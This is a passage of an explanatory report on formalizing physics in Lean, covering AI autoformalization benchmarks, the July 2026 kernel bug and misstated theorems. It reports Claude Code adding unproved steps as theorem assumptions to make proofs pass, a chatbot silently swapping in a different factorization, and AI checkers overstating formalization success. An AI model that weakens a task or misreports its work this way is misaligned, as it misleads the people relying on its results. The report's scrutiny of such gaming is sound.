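Lean users raised a different objection when Douglas announced the project (*Formalization of quantum field theory*, 2026) on their forum that February. Kim Morrison, a forum moderator, asked about plans to make the code reusable, "useful to others" and not "merely true". Tooby-Smith pointed out that the project had written its own definition of spacetime although PhysLean already had one. He estimated that good design and integration make up at least half the work of a formalization, and wanted the group to tell physicists that it had not yet done this part.

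Hoback, one of Douglas's co-authors, agreed that the code needed "a huge overhaul" and said their draft stated this. She defended the early release, saying others could already use the parts they needed. Douglas expected to rewrite most of the code and thought it was too soon to build it into a larger library.

In his November slides, Tooby-Smith sees a place for both approaches. He compares a quick formalization to a small path through a forest, which is fast to make but hard for others to follow, and a standard library to a road. Quick projects explore new areas, but without a library each has to prove the same basic results again, and their definitions soon become incompatible.

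PhyslibAlpha, a separate section of the Physlib repository, is his attempt to connect the two. It builds on the main library and accepts large, imperfect or AI-generated contributions after a "one-look" review, in which a reviewer checks that the content is mainstream physics, looks reasonable, adds no axioms and is in the right place. The maintainers do not promise to repair the code if a later change breaks it. Lean checks theorems in PhyslibAlpha just as it checks those in the main library, but reviewers scrutinize the definitions much less.

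Douglas and colleagues share the concern about fragmentation but doubt that one central library can handle all the work. They compare it to mathematics having a single refereed journal. They suggest several specialized libraries, or shared standards that would let independent projects work together without a full review of each.

### What resists formalization

Tooby-Smith argues that physics without a rigorous justification can still be suitable for Lean if it has a mathematically well-defined formulation. For example, a physicist may drop a term from an equation to make it solvable, without proof that this is safe. "Assume that this term is zero" is still a clear hypothesis, so Lean can check exact results about the simplified model, although those results do not show how close the model is to the original.

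Rounding is harder to formalize. A physicist may replace both 800 and 1,200 by 1,000 but would be reluctant to replace 1,200 by 800. If "approximately equal" followed the same rules as "equal", the first two replacements would justify the third. A formal version could replace each approximation by a bound, such as "differs by at most 200", which physics papers often leave out. But the bounds add up from step to step, here to 400, and someone has to carry them through the whole calculation.

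The path integral, a sum over all possible configurations of a field, is a standard tool of quantum field theory. It is hard to define rigorously because the space of configurations has infinitely many dimensions and therefore no useful uniform measure. In such a space, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ¼. A uniform measure would give the small balls equal volume, so if the large ball has finite volume, each small ball must have volume zero. Countably many small balls cover the spaces in question, so the whole space would have volume zero too. For the free field, a Gaussian distribution can be used instead. Nobody has found a rigorous replacement for the interacting theories of the Standard Model in four dimensions.

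Physicists usually avoid the full path integral by using perturbation theory, in which they expand a prediction in powers of the interaction strength g. An integral over one variable shows what can go wrong:

Z(g) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−x²/2 − g·x⁴) dx = 1 − 3g + 52.5g² − 1,732.5g³ + …

For g = 0.01, the terms shrink until the g⁷ term, which is about 0.0004 in size, and then grow without limit. The series diverges for every g except zero. If it converged for some nonzero g, it would also converge for small negative g, where all its terms are positive and add up to Z(g). But for negative g, x²/2 + g·x⁴ has no lower bound, so Z(g) is infinite.

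Lean can handle this example. The integral defines Z(g) without the series, and for positive g the error from stopping early is never larger than the first term left out. Interacting four-dimensional field theories have no known counterpart to the integral. Without one, nobody can state what the first few terms are supposed to approximate or prove how good the approximation is. The mathematical physicist John Baez, replying under Woit's post, called it frustrating that "we still don't really know what our quantum field theories predict". He wrote that most experts think these series diverge too, even though their first terms often match experiments very well.

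The rules for calculating those terms are well defined, however, so a library can contain them. Physlib includes Wick's theorem, which reduces products of quantum fields to sums over pairs and underlies the use of Feynman diagrams. The coefficient 3 in the series above is a simple case, since it counts the ways to sort four x's into two pairs. Lean can use rules like Wick's theorem to check whether a physicist has calculated a term correctly, but not whether the sum of a few terms is close to the theory's true prediction.

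Some rigorous physics is hard to formalize because it involves long algebraic calculations, and Lean requires a proof of every step. Douglas and colleagues count these calculations, which are common in theoretical physics, among their greatest difficulties. They suggest having a specialized program do the algebra and return a certificate that a proof assistant can check. For instance, factoring a large polynomial can take a long search, but multiplying the factors is enough to confirm the answer.

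## Using AI to translate physics into Lean

Tooby-Smith wrote his Higgs code mostly by hand in early 2026, when AI systems were already producing far larger Lean projects. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, October 2026) reviews what such systems can do for physics. It reports that AI is now very good at proving a theorem that someone has already stated in Lean, but less reliable at writing definitions and organizing a library.

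Lean accepts or rejects a proof automatically, so an AI system can try many proofs and keep one that works. The AI system doesn't get this feedback on definitions, because no program can check in the same way whether a definition means what a physicist intended.

### From text to checked code

Autoformalization starts from ordinary text, for example: "The potential a·s + b·s² of a single doublet has a lower bound if b is positive." A language model turns this into a Lean statement and leaves the proof open:

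```lean
theorem one_doublet_bounded (a b : ℝ) (hb : 0 < b) :
    ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ s : ℝ, 0 ≤ s → c ≤ a * s + b * s ^ 2 := by sorry
```

Lean then tries to compile the statement. First attempts often fail, sometimes only because of notation. If the model had written `a s` for the product of a and s, as on paper, Lean would have treated a as a function and reported an error. The system passes error messages back to the model, which revises the code until it compiles.

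Next, the same model or a specialized prover writes a proof to replace `sorry`. In this example, it has to find a suitable c, such as −a²/(4b), which comes from completing the square as before. If Lean rejects the proof, the error message again goes back to the model.

Finally, someone has to compare the Lean statement with the text, because Lean would also accept a version with `∀ s` before `∃ c`, which would make every potential count as stable.

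AI systems increasingly do part of this comparison too. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that reads the PDF of a whole mathematics paper and works out which results depend on which. Separate AI agents then write the Lean statements, check their meaning and construct the proofs.

### FormalPhysics: 200 translated problems

*FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) presents FormalPhysics, a set of 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics or electromagnetism, with written solutions and Lean versions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did the writing. Once the code for a problem compiled, a model compared it with the original text, and a physicist decided whether to accept it or ask for another revision. One physicist completed the set within a month for about $50.

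The group then tested how well models translate the problem statements without a physicist's help. Five models attempted each problem once, then again with Lean's error messages. Three models also worked as agents, with up to 25 rounds of correction. In the table, the first number is the percentage of translations that compiled, and the second is the percentage that preserved the logic of the problem.

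| Model | One attempt | With error messages | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14.5 / 76.5 | 17 / 82 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5 / 73 | 7.5 / 77 | 31 / 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13 / 27.5 | 4.5 / 23 | Not tested |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 51.5 / 10.5 | 23 / 9.5 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1 / 24 | 1 / 23 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Sonnet-14B | Not tested | Not tested | 52 / 10.5 |
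| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Not tested | Not tested | 5.5 / 59 |

GPT-5.1's translations usually looked like the right statement but did not compile. Half of the translations from Kimina, a small model trained for this task, compiled, but few matched the physics. Meadows and colleagues call this a trade-off between compiling and faithfulness, but the correlation they report is close to zero, so a method's success at compiling does not predict how faithful its translations are.

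The second number in each pair comes from another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which answered yes or no for each translation. A smaller model judged the same translations and found the logic preserved in only 28% of GPT-5.1's first attempts, compared with GPT-4.1-mini's 76.5%. Both judges ranked GPT-5.1 first, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

All the code in FormalPhysics compiles, but GPT-4.1-mini rated the logic as preserved in only 72% of the problems, even though a physicist had checked them. That was the lowest figure of the seven datasets compared, and the other six contain only mathematics. The main reason is that Lean's library didn't directly support vector calculus or Dirac notation, the usual way to write quantum states, so the AI models doing the translation replaced these with simpler objects. In an electricity problem that called for an integral, Lean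 checked only that x − 0 = x. In another problem, a quantum state became a single complex number z, and Lean checked little more than z·z* = |z|². More than three quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs contain a simplification of this kind.

In about a quarter of the problems, the Lean version improves on the physics text by stating assumptions the text left out, such as that a denominator is not zero.

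### LeanPhysBench: proving statements written by experts

In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on a later step, finding a proof. Their framework, Lean4PHYS, includes LeanPhysBench, a benchmark of 200 Lean statements, 104 from university textbooks and 96 from physics competitions. One expert wrote each statement, and at least two others checked it against the original problem. The models received the finished statements, so their scores don't measure how well they translate physics into Lean.

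In one textbook problem, an object's position is 3t² − 2t, in metres and seconds. The task is to prove that its acceleration a is 6 m/s² and its initial velocity v₀ is −2 m/s. The Lean statement includes, as a hypothesis, the law that position equals a·t²/2 + v₀·t. Setting t = 1 and t = 2 gives two equations, a/2 + v₀ = 1 and 2a + 2v₀ = 8, and only these values of a and v₀ solve both. Most of the physics is in the hypotheses, so the proof is mainly algebra with units.

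The framework also includes PhysLib, a library of units and physical laws that is separate from Tooby-Smith's Physlib despite the similar name. Each model had 16 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt produced a correct proof. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with and without the library in the model's input.

| Model | Without library | With library |
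|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 12.5 | 16 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 10 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Without the library, the three provers specialized in mathematics did best, apparently because the general models could not guess how the unfamiliar unit system worked. With the library, Gemini and Claude overtook them. But Gemini solved only two of the 34 hardest competition problems, while each specialized prover solved four. Many of these problems involve calculus, inequalities or proving that some number exists, all of which are also part of the Higgs stability proof.

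### Results from newer models

Every model in these two studies is now out of date. By October 2026, Krippendorf and colleagues were using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help with the wording of their article and the scripts for its figures.

*Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested models from between the two generations on harder material. GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M3 were given 76 theorems to prove, including steps of Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers. Harder theorems counted for more. GPT-5.5 did best, with 60.4 points out of 100 on quantum algorithms and 59.6 on quantum information. A library of proved results again helped. Without it, GPT-5.5 scored 15.9 points lower on quantum information. These figures come from single runs, and GPT-5.5 used different agent software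 from the other three.

Some of the tasks were also easier than intended. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) points out two flawed statements, one of which is trivially true because its quantifiers are in the wrong order.

Yin's group, most of whom work for Axiomatic AI, used AI agents to formalize 505 of the 687 numbered items in Nielsen and Chuang's textbook *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*. The items they left out include essay questions, plots and anything that needs infinite-dimensional spaces. They turned the result into a benchmark of 1,019 theorems, all with Lean proofs, which is five times the size of LeanPhysBench. The book suits Lean unusually well because Mathlib already covers most of the finite-dimensional algebra it uses.

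In November, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on 341 tasks from advanced mathematics. It found that success depends less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model can build the definitions and lemmas missing from the library. If the same holds in physics, progress there will be uneven, because large parts of the subject have almost no library to build on.

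### Millions of lines in a year

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an article on AI in mathematics, states that autoformalization "began to work in earnest" in 2026. Two projects show how quickly the scale changed. In the first, human experts had written about 22,000 lines of definitions and statements for a proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., then took three weeks to fill in the missing proofs, finishing by March and bringing the total to 181,000 lines.

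On 4 September, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which builds in part on a community project. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib and over 80 times as many as the main part of Physlib. Krippendorf and colleagues accept that it is correct but think it may be much longer than necessary and would be hard for a person to review. They also warn that submitting AI-written code to a shared library often shifts work from the authors to the library's reviewers.

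### A plasma theorem with no handwritten code

The best-documented example in physics is *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026), which dates from the same month as Tooby-Smith's paper. It describes a proof about a plasma of colliding charged particles in a periodic box. If the plasma is in a steady state and meets some technical conditions, its temperature and density are the same everywhere, the electric field is zero and the magnetic field is constant. The individual arguments were known, but Ilin found no earlier proof of the full result.

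Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Anthropic's Claude Code then turned it into 10,445 lines of Lean, over six times the length of the Higgs code, with help from Aristotle, a specialized prover. Ilin wrote no code but supervised the work for about 50 hours over ten days. His subscription cost $200. The same computation would have cost about $6,300 at the developer's pay-per-use prices.

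Ilin's supervision mostly consisted of keeping Claude Code from weakening the theorem. When Claude Code could not prove a step, it tended to add the step to the theorem's assumptions, and after four days there were 42 assumptions. Ilin insisted that it prove whatever it could, which left 12. When he announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, quickly noticed that the code required certain functions to be analytic, a much stronger condition than the smoothness Ilin had intended. Ilin and the AI had both missed this, but the correction was easy and made the theorem more general.

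Other research-level results have since been formalized, and Yin and colleagues list several from quantum physics. One is a theorem about matrix-product states, a compact way to describe chains of quantum particles. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac formalized it in July with a team of AI agents.

### What AI would have changed in the Higgs project

AI could probably have written most of Tooby-Smith's proofs. Many of them, such as working out J2 and J4 for the counterexample, are short calculations that Lean can check immediately.

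AI might also have found the error in the 2006 paper. Aristotle proved 111 of the 220 statements that Ilin's project submitted to it and showed that 28 others were false, typically in about half an hour each. The paper's claim that condition C guarantees stability is also false, and it has a counterexample with simple parameters. But an agent that behaved like Ilin's could instead have added the missing condition, a limit on J2²/J4, to the theorem's assumptions. The new theorem would have been true, and Lean would have accepted it. Someone would then have had to compare its assumptions with the paper's to find the error.

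In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) considers unjustified assumptions the characteristic error of AI-written physics, and proposes listing every physical assumption as a named hypothesis. He does this for the Seiberg–Witten solution, a widely trusted result in quantum field theory that nobody can yet prove rigorously. Lean checks that the conclusions follow from the hypotheses, so physicists can concentrate on whether to believe the hypotheses.

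For the Higgs paper, a physicist would still have had to choose and check the fields, the potential with its fourteen parameters, and the definition of stability. AI can help by writing tests that a wrong definition would fail, as Krippendorf and colleagues recommend. For example, if Φ2 is zero, the potential should reduce to m11²|Φ1|² + ½λ1|Φ1|⁴. This test would catch a wrong factor in front of λ1 but not one in front of λ3, whose term vanishes when Φ2 is zero, so someone who knows the model has to decide which tests are enough.

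## What a machine-checked physics result does and does not guarantee

When a physicist reports that Lean has checked a result, a reader can still ask four questions about it, each with a different kind of answer.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the checker accept only valid proofs? | Independent checkers, and proofs about the checkers themselves |
| Does the proof rely on hidden assumptions? | A Lean command that lists the axioms behind a theorem |
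| Does the formal statement mean what the text says? | A reader who understands both the code and the subject |
| Does the mathematics describe nature? | Experiments, and physicists who relate them to the mathematics |

### The kernel bug of July 2026

The kernel is the part of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid. Search routines such as `nlinarith` only construct proofs for the kernel to check, so a bug in one of them may waste an author's time but cannot make a false theorem pass. A bug in the kernel itself can let a false theorem through, and so could a contradiction in the rules it applies.

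There is good reason to trust Lean's rules, because a contradiction in them would also be a contradiction in a well-studied extension of ordinary mathematics, set theory with added axioms for certain very large infinite sets. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, refers readers who are used to set theory to a 1997 paper by Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate back if set theory has the added axioms. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, go further and prove that Lean's logic and this extended set theory have exactly the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. This covers statements about the stability of a potential, since a set of natural numbers can encode a real number.

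The program that applies the rules did have a bug. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean refutation of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the refutation, but it was not a valid proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone could have used the same bug to make Lean accept any statement.

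*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested data types, such as a tree in which every node contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the inner part, here "list of trees", with an auxiliary type. Some types have a parameter that none of their data use, and the kernel left such parameters out of the auxiliary type before checking them. A user could put an expression with a type error in such a parameter and derive `False` from it.

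De Moura, Lean's chief architect, says the developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug. The bug was also hard to trigger by accident, because Lean's front end, which reads an author's code, catches the type error. Only a program that sends its definition directly to the kernel could exploit it.

Lean can export its proofs so other programs can recheck them. The best-known independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. But the Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. The file used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it where Lean's kernel did not check. An up-to-date nanoda rejected the file. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied this part of the kernel's design.

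In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He compared storing whole proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that then breaks down too. Two days later, de Moura had examples from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. The independent checker nanoda caught every one he found. This only partly answers Paulson, because Selsam was looking for bugs and nobody had mistaken his test cases for real proofs.

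De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that Lean came with four additional checkers by October. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it can never accept a proof of `False`, provided the set theory behind that machine-checked proof is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which is somewhat circular, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. The developers therefore also made a version in another language, with a different compiler. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the AI that wrote con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean users ran the checker on November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to.

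### Axioms and placeholders

A proof can also pass every checker because it assumes what it should prove. The simplest case is `sorry`, the placeholder that closes any goal. Lean's editor puts a double check mark next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the mark appears even if the proof uses an earlier lemma that ends in `sorry`. A command reveals this:

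```lean
#print axioms V_bounded
```

For the lemma about x⁴ − x² at the start of this report, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets an author treat equivalent objects as equal, as a physicist does with fields that differ by a gauge transformation. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. If the list also contains `sorryAx`, some part of the proof is missing. Any other name is usually an axiom that an author added.

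Suppose someone stuck on the 2006 proof had declared "condition C implies stability" as an axiom. Lean would have accepted Theorem 1, and the command would have listed the new axiom by name. This axiom would have been worse than a gap in one proof, because Tooby-Smith's counterexample contradicts it and the two together prove `False`.

The command does not list a theorem's hypotheses or the definitions it uses. If the same person had added a limit on J2²/J4 as a hypothesis of the theorem, the list would have shown nothing unusual. The formula for the potential V is a definition, so a wrong coefficient in it would not appear either.

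The Lean manual treats both unreviewed AI-written proofs and deliberately deceptive code as potentially malicious, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A reader writes the intended statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement. This prevents code from changing a theorem's meaning unnoticed, but it relies on a sound kernel. The July bug could also bypass comparator, according to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in The Lean Language Reference.

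In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, proposed four tests for claims that Lean has checked a theorem:

- Does the Lean statement match the one in the text?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it use only the standard axioms?
- Does a second kernel agree?

Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

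Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website applied these tests to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them. Two files no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean, and eight theorems used an axiom that the site had not listed. Thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved, which was the most common fault and one that a kernel cannot find. The sample is small and comes from one unnamed author, who has since corrected the problems.

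### Statements that compile but mean something else

Buzzard gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An author would soon notice the error, because no proof of the statement would compile.

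Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Here is a plausible attempt to define stability through the lowest energy:

```lean
noncomputable def lowestEnergy (V : ℝ → ℝ) : ℝ := ⨅ x, V x
def IsStable (V : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop := ∃ c : ℝ, c ≤ lowestEnergy V
```

The symbol `⨅` stands for the greatest lower bound, and `noncomputable` means that the definition need not include a method for calculating it. The first definition correctly gives −1/4 for x⁴ − x². But x² − x⁴ has no lower bound, and in such cases Mathlib assigns the value 0. The second definition then requires only that some number c be no greater than 0, and such a number exists. Every potential therefore counts as stable under this definition, and all the checkers would accept a proof of this.

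Bastounis and colleagues discuss a similar trap, in which Lean gives 0 as the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean is also a trap because it is truncated, meaning that it gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. For example, 6 − 20 is 0. If someone writes "p + q − n = 0" instead of "p + q = n", the primes p = q = 3 therefore satisfy it for every n from 6 upwards. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately used truncated subtraction to misstate the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, and six kernels accepted a proof of the misstated version.

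Such mistakes also happen by accident. In the Lean community's Zulip chat archive, a contributor describes approving an AI-written version of a lemma that compiled and "looked" right but was not the statement he had intended. He adds that a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy, but that an AI tool might not.

Proving a hard theorem can be evidence that its definitions are right. Some theorems in September's wave of large formalizations and the months after it needed thousands of lines of definitions to state. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He has met nobody who claims to have checked them all, and he considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that they are correct. A wrong definition of one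 group would probably have made the classification false, and hence unprovable. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition like `IsStable` above, which makes the theorem trivial.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even when a correctly stated theorem has been machine-checked, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a written proof based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot silently used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the Lean proof compiled.

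Bastounis and colleagues' main example is a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, a smooth flow subject to a suitable force can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version together. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* presented the Lean version as the most important part, because anyone can run it without trusting the company. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean version establishes the theorem, but deny that it verifies the argument in the paper.

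One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional periodic surface, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem requires the first m + 5.

The two bounds differ because the proofs use different estimates. Both proofs split F into waves with frequencies k. If the first r derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k is at most about |k|^(−r) in size. Solving for φ can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m. The contributions are therefore at most about |k|⁻³ with r = m + 4, and about |k|⁻⁴ with r = m + 5. In two dimensions both add up to a finite total, so the paper's bound is plausible, but Lean has checked only the weaker bound, with r = m + 5. That bound is enough for the Lean proof because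 the functions have derivatives of every order.

A second mismatch involves the pressure, in a step toward showing that two solutions are the same. The paper bounds an integral using only the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference, and it is proved differently.

Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper's proof is wrong, and neither mismatch matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, or to learn from the written argument, would be relying on steps that Lean never checked.

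They also prove that no program can always decide whether a faithful translation exists. For example, a text might define a number as the smallest n for which a given polynomial equation containing n has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution for every n, the definition is meaningless, and no algorithm can detect this in every case. This result applies to a program that must handle every possible text, so a physicist can still check the fourteen parameters in one particular potential.

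*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) discusses the Navier–Stokes example and largely agrees. It adds that comparing the two statements is enough to expose the missing derivative, even though the Lean code compiles. It concedes that this comparison would not help with the polynomial, where the statements match and only the proofs differ.

Using more AI to compare statements has had mixed results. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the accuracy checks. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked at one of the books and could not find a target statement without a fatal error, although Meta had counted 56% of them as formalized.

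### Potentials, Yang–Mills theory and nature

A Lean proof about a potential takes the potential as given. For a single Higgs doublet, Lean can prove that V = a·s + b·s² has a lower bound if b is positive, but the value of b has to come from experiments. Measurements of the weak force put the Higgs field in empty space at v = 246 GeV, and the Higgs boson has a mass m of about 125 GeV. For this potential m² = 2bv², so b is about 0.13.

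That calculation assumes that V stops at s². Physicists usually leave out higher powers for theoretical reasons, but nature may not. With an additional term c·s³, the formula becomes

m² = 2bv² + 3cv⁴.

If cv² is 0.2, for example, b has to be about −0.17 to give the same mass. A potential with this b would fail the stability test for a single doublet, even though the new term makes V rise at large s. Both potentials fit the two measurements, and physicists could prove a correct theorem about each in Lean. They need other data to tell the potentials apart, such as how often collisions produce pairs of Higgs bosons, which depends on more of the shape of V than those measurements do.

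The uncertainty is larger in the two-doublet model because no experiment has found a second doublet. A machine-checked proof that some version of the model is stable would leave that version as a possible description of nature, but would not make a second doublet more likely to exist.

Physicists sometimes also have to decide whether the mathematics describes the theory they had in mind. Yang–Mills theories describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, and physicists have used them successfully for decades without a rigorous definition of the full quantum theory. 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists*, a blog post by a science journalist and former theoretical physicist, discusses OpenAI's announcement that it had constructed such a theory. OpenAI asked David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, to have the result checked. He assembled a team that includes Arthur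 Jaffe and Michael Douglas, and the team chose to check and explain the result before releasing it.

According to the post, even if the mathematics works, physicists must judge whether it "actually represents Yang-Mills theory". Axioms may not settle this, since a field that is zero everywhere satisfied all five axioms in the free-field project. Physicists could check whether the force in a proposed Yang–Mills theory weakens at short distances, as Gross and others predicted and experiments have confirmed for the strong force. A construction without this property would not be the theory they wanted, though it might still be good mathematics.

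The blogger suggests releasing the Lean code before the paper, so that others can start working out what it proves. He also says AI might one day use proofs to settle disputes within theoretical physics, such as whether loop quantum gravity, a proposed quantum theory of gravity, can describe a world like ours. This would require axioms for the theory and better AI, and he is unsure whether it will happen. Even then, physicists would need experiments to find out which theory of quantum gravity is correct.

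### How secure is the Bath result?

Tooby-Smith's refutation of condition C does well on all four questions. Although he published months before the July bug was fixed, the bug is not a serious worry because exploiting it requires code that bypasses Lean's usual checks. Anyone who doubts this can run the proof through the newer checkers. A reader can also list the axioms behind the final lemma with one line of Lean code.

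Checking what the formal statement means takes more work, because a reader has to compare the main definitions with the 2006 paper. But there are only a few definitions, and Tooby-Smith presents them alongside the physics.

Maniatis and colleagues claimed that their test works for every potential of a certain form, so one exception refutes the claim, whether or not the Higgs fields in our universe have that potential. A physicist who used the corrected theorem to argue for a particular model would have to consider whether the mathematics describes nature.

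Readers can confirm the counterexample without the Lean code, which is the best protection against an error in that code. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman calls belief in a Lean-verified theorem "basically an appeal to authority" until the believer has studied the proof. Studying the counterexample takes a few minutes with pen and paper. The reader checks J2 at the one point where J4 is zero, then puts a simple family of fields into the potential and sees V fall without limit. An undiscovered kernel bug or a mistyped definition could undermine the Lean proof, but it would not affect this calculation.

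## How many physics papers contain errors of this kind

The 2006 paper was one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone had tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith had picked it as a safe choice. He writes that its failure could lead to a "worrying extrapolation" that physicists have published many errors of the same kind.

The claim is about the number of errors, not the share of papers that contain one. If 0.5% of papers have a false main theorem, that is 50 in every 10,000, which is arguably many. But someone who read a hundred of those papers would probably not come across a false one.

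### What one failure can show

Suppose that Lean users had tried five papers, chosen at random, and one had failed. The observed failure rate is 20%, but the true rate p could be very different. The usual 95% interval leaves out the rates at which such a result would be too surprising. The chance of at least one failure in five is

1 − (1 − p)⁵,

which is only 2.5% when p is about 0.5%. The chance of at most one failure is

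(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴,

which is only 2.5% when p is about 72%. The interval therefore runs from 0.5% to 72%. The same calculation for other numbers of papers gives:

| Papers tried, one of which failed | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.6% to 81% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |

These intervals assume that the number of papers was fixed in advance, but people only started asking about the rate because a paper had failed. If the count stops at the first failure, and that is the fifth paper, the upper end drops to 60%, because four papers passed first. If it is the tenth, the upper end drops to 34%. The lower ends stay the same.

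Nobody seems to have kept a list of attempts, so it is uncertain which row of the table applies. Tooby-Smith's slides give the size of Physlib in lines of code per field, not in papers. Krippendorf and colleagues trace formalized physics back more than a decade, to work on optical systems, special relativity and thermodynamics, among other subjects. Much of that work covers standard theory that doesn't come from any single paper.

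A strict count, limited to research results translated into Lean from a particular publication by March 2026, has at least four entries: two theories of gas adsorption, the 2024 proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, and the two-Higgs-doublet paper. Only the Higgs paper had a false main theorem, though the other three had omissions or imprecisions. With one failure in four, the true rate could be from about one paper in 160 to four in five. Counting other proof assistants and the older parts of Physlib would add papers and lower the upper end of that range, but probably not enough to show how common such errors are.

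### Why the sample is not random

Tooby-Smith chose a paper he trusted. If his judgement was sound, similar papers he trusted less should fail more often, and the true error rate is higher than his one case suggests.

However, he trusted the paper partly for its mathematical style, which may not protect against this kind of error. Theorem 1 was meant to classify every potential, including the borderline ones. A physicist who claims only that a potential is stable when its quartic part is strictly positive makes no claim about the borderline cases, and so cannot make the same mistake. Papers in a mathematical style may therefore contain more false theorems than other physics papers because they contain more theorems.

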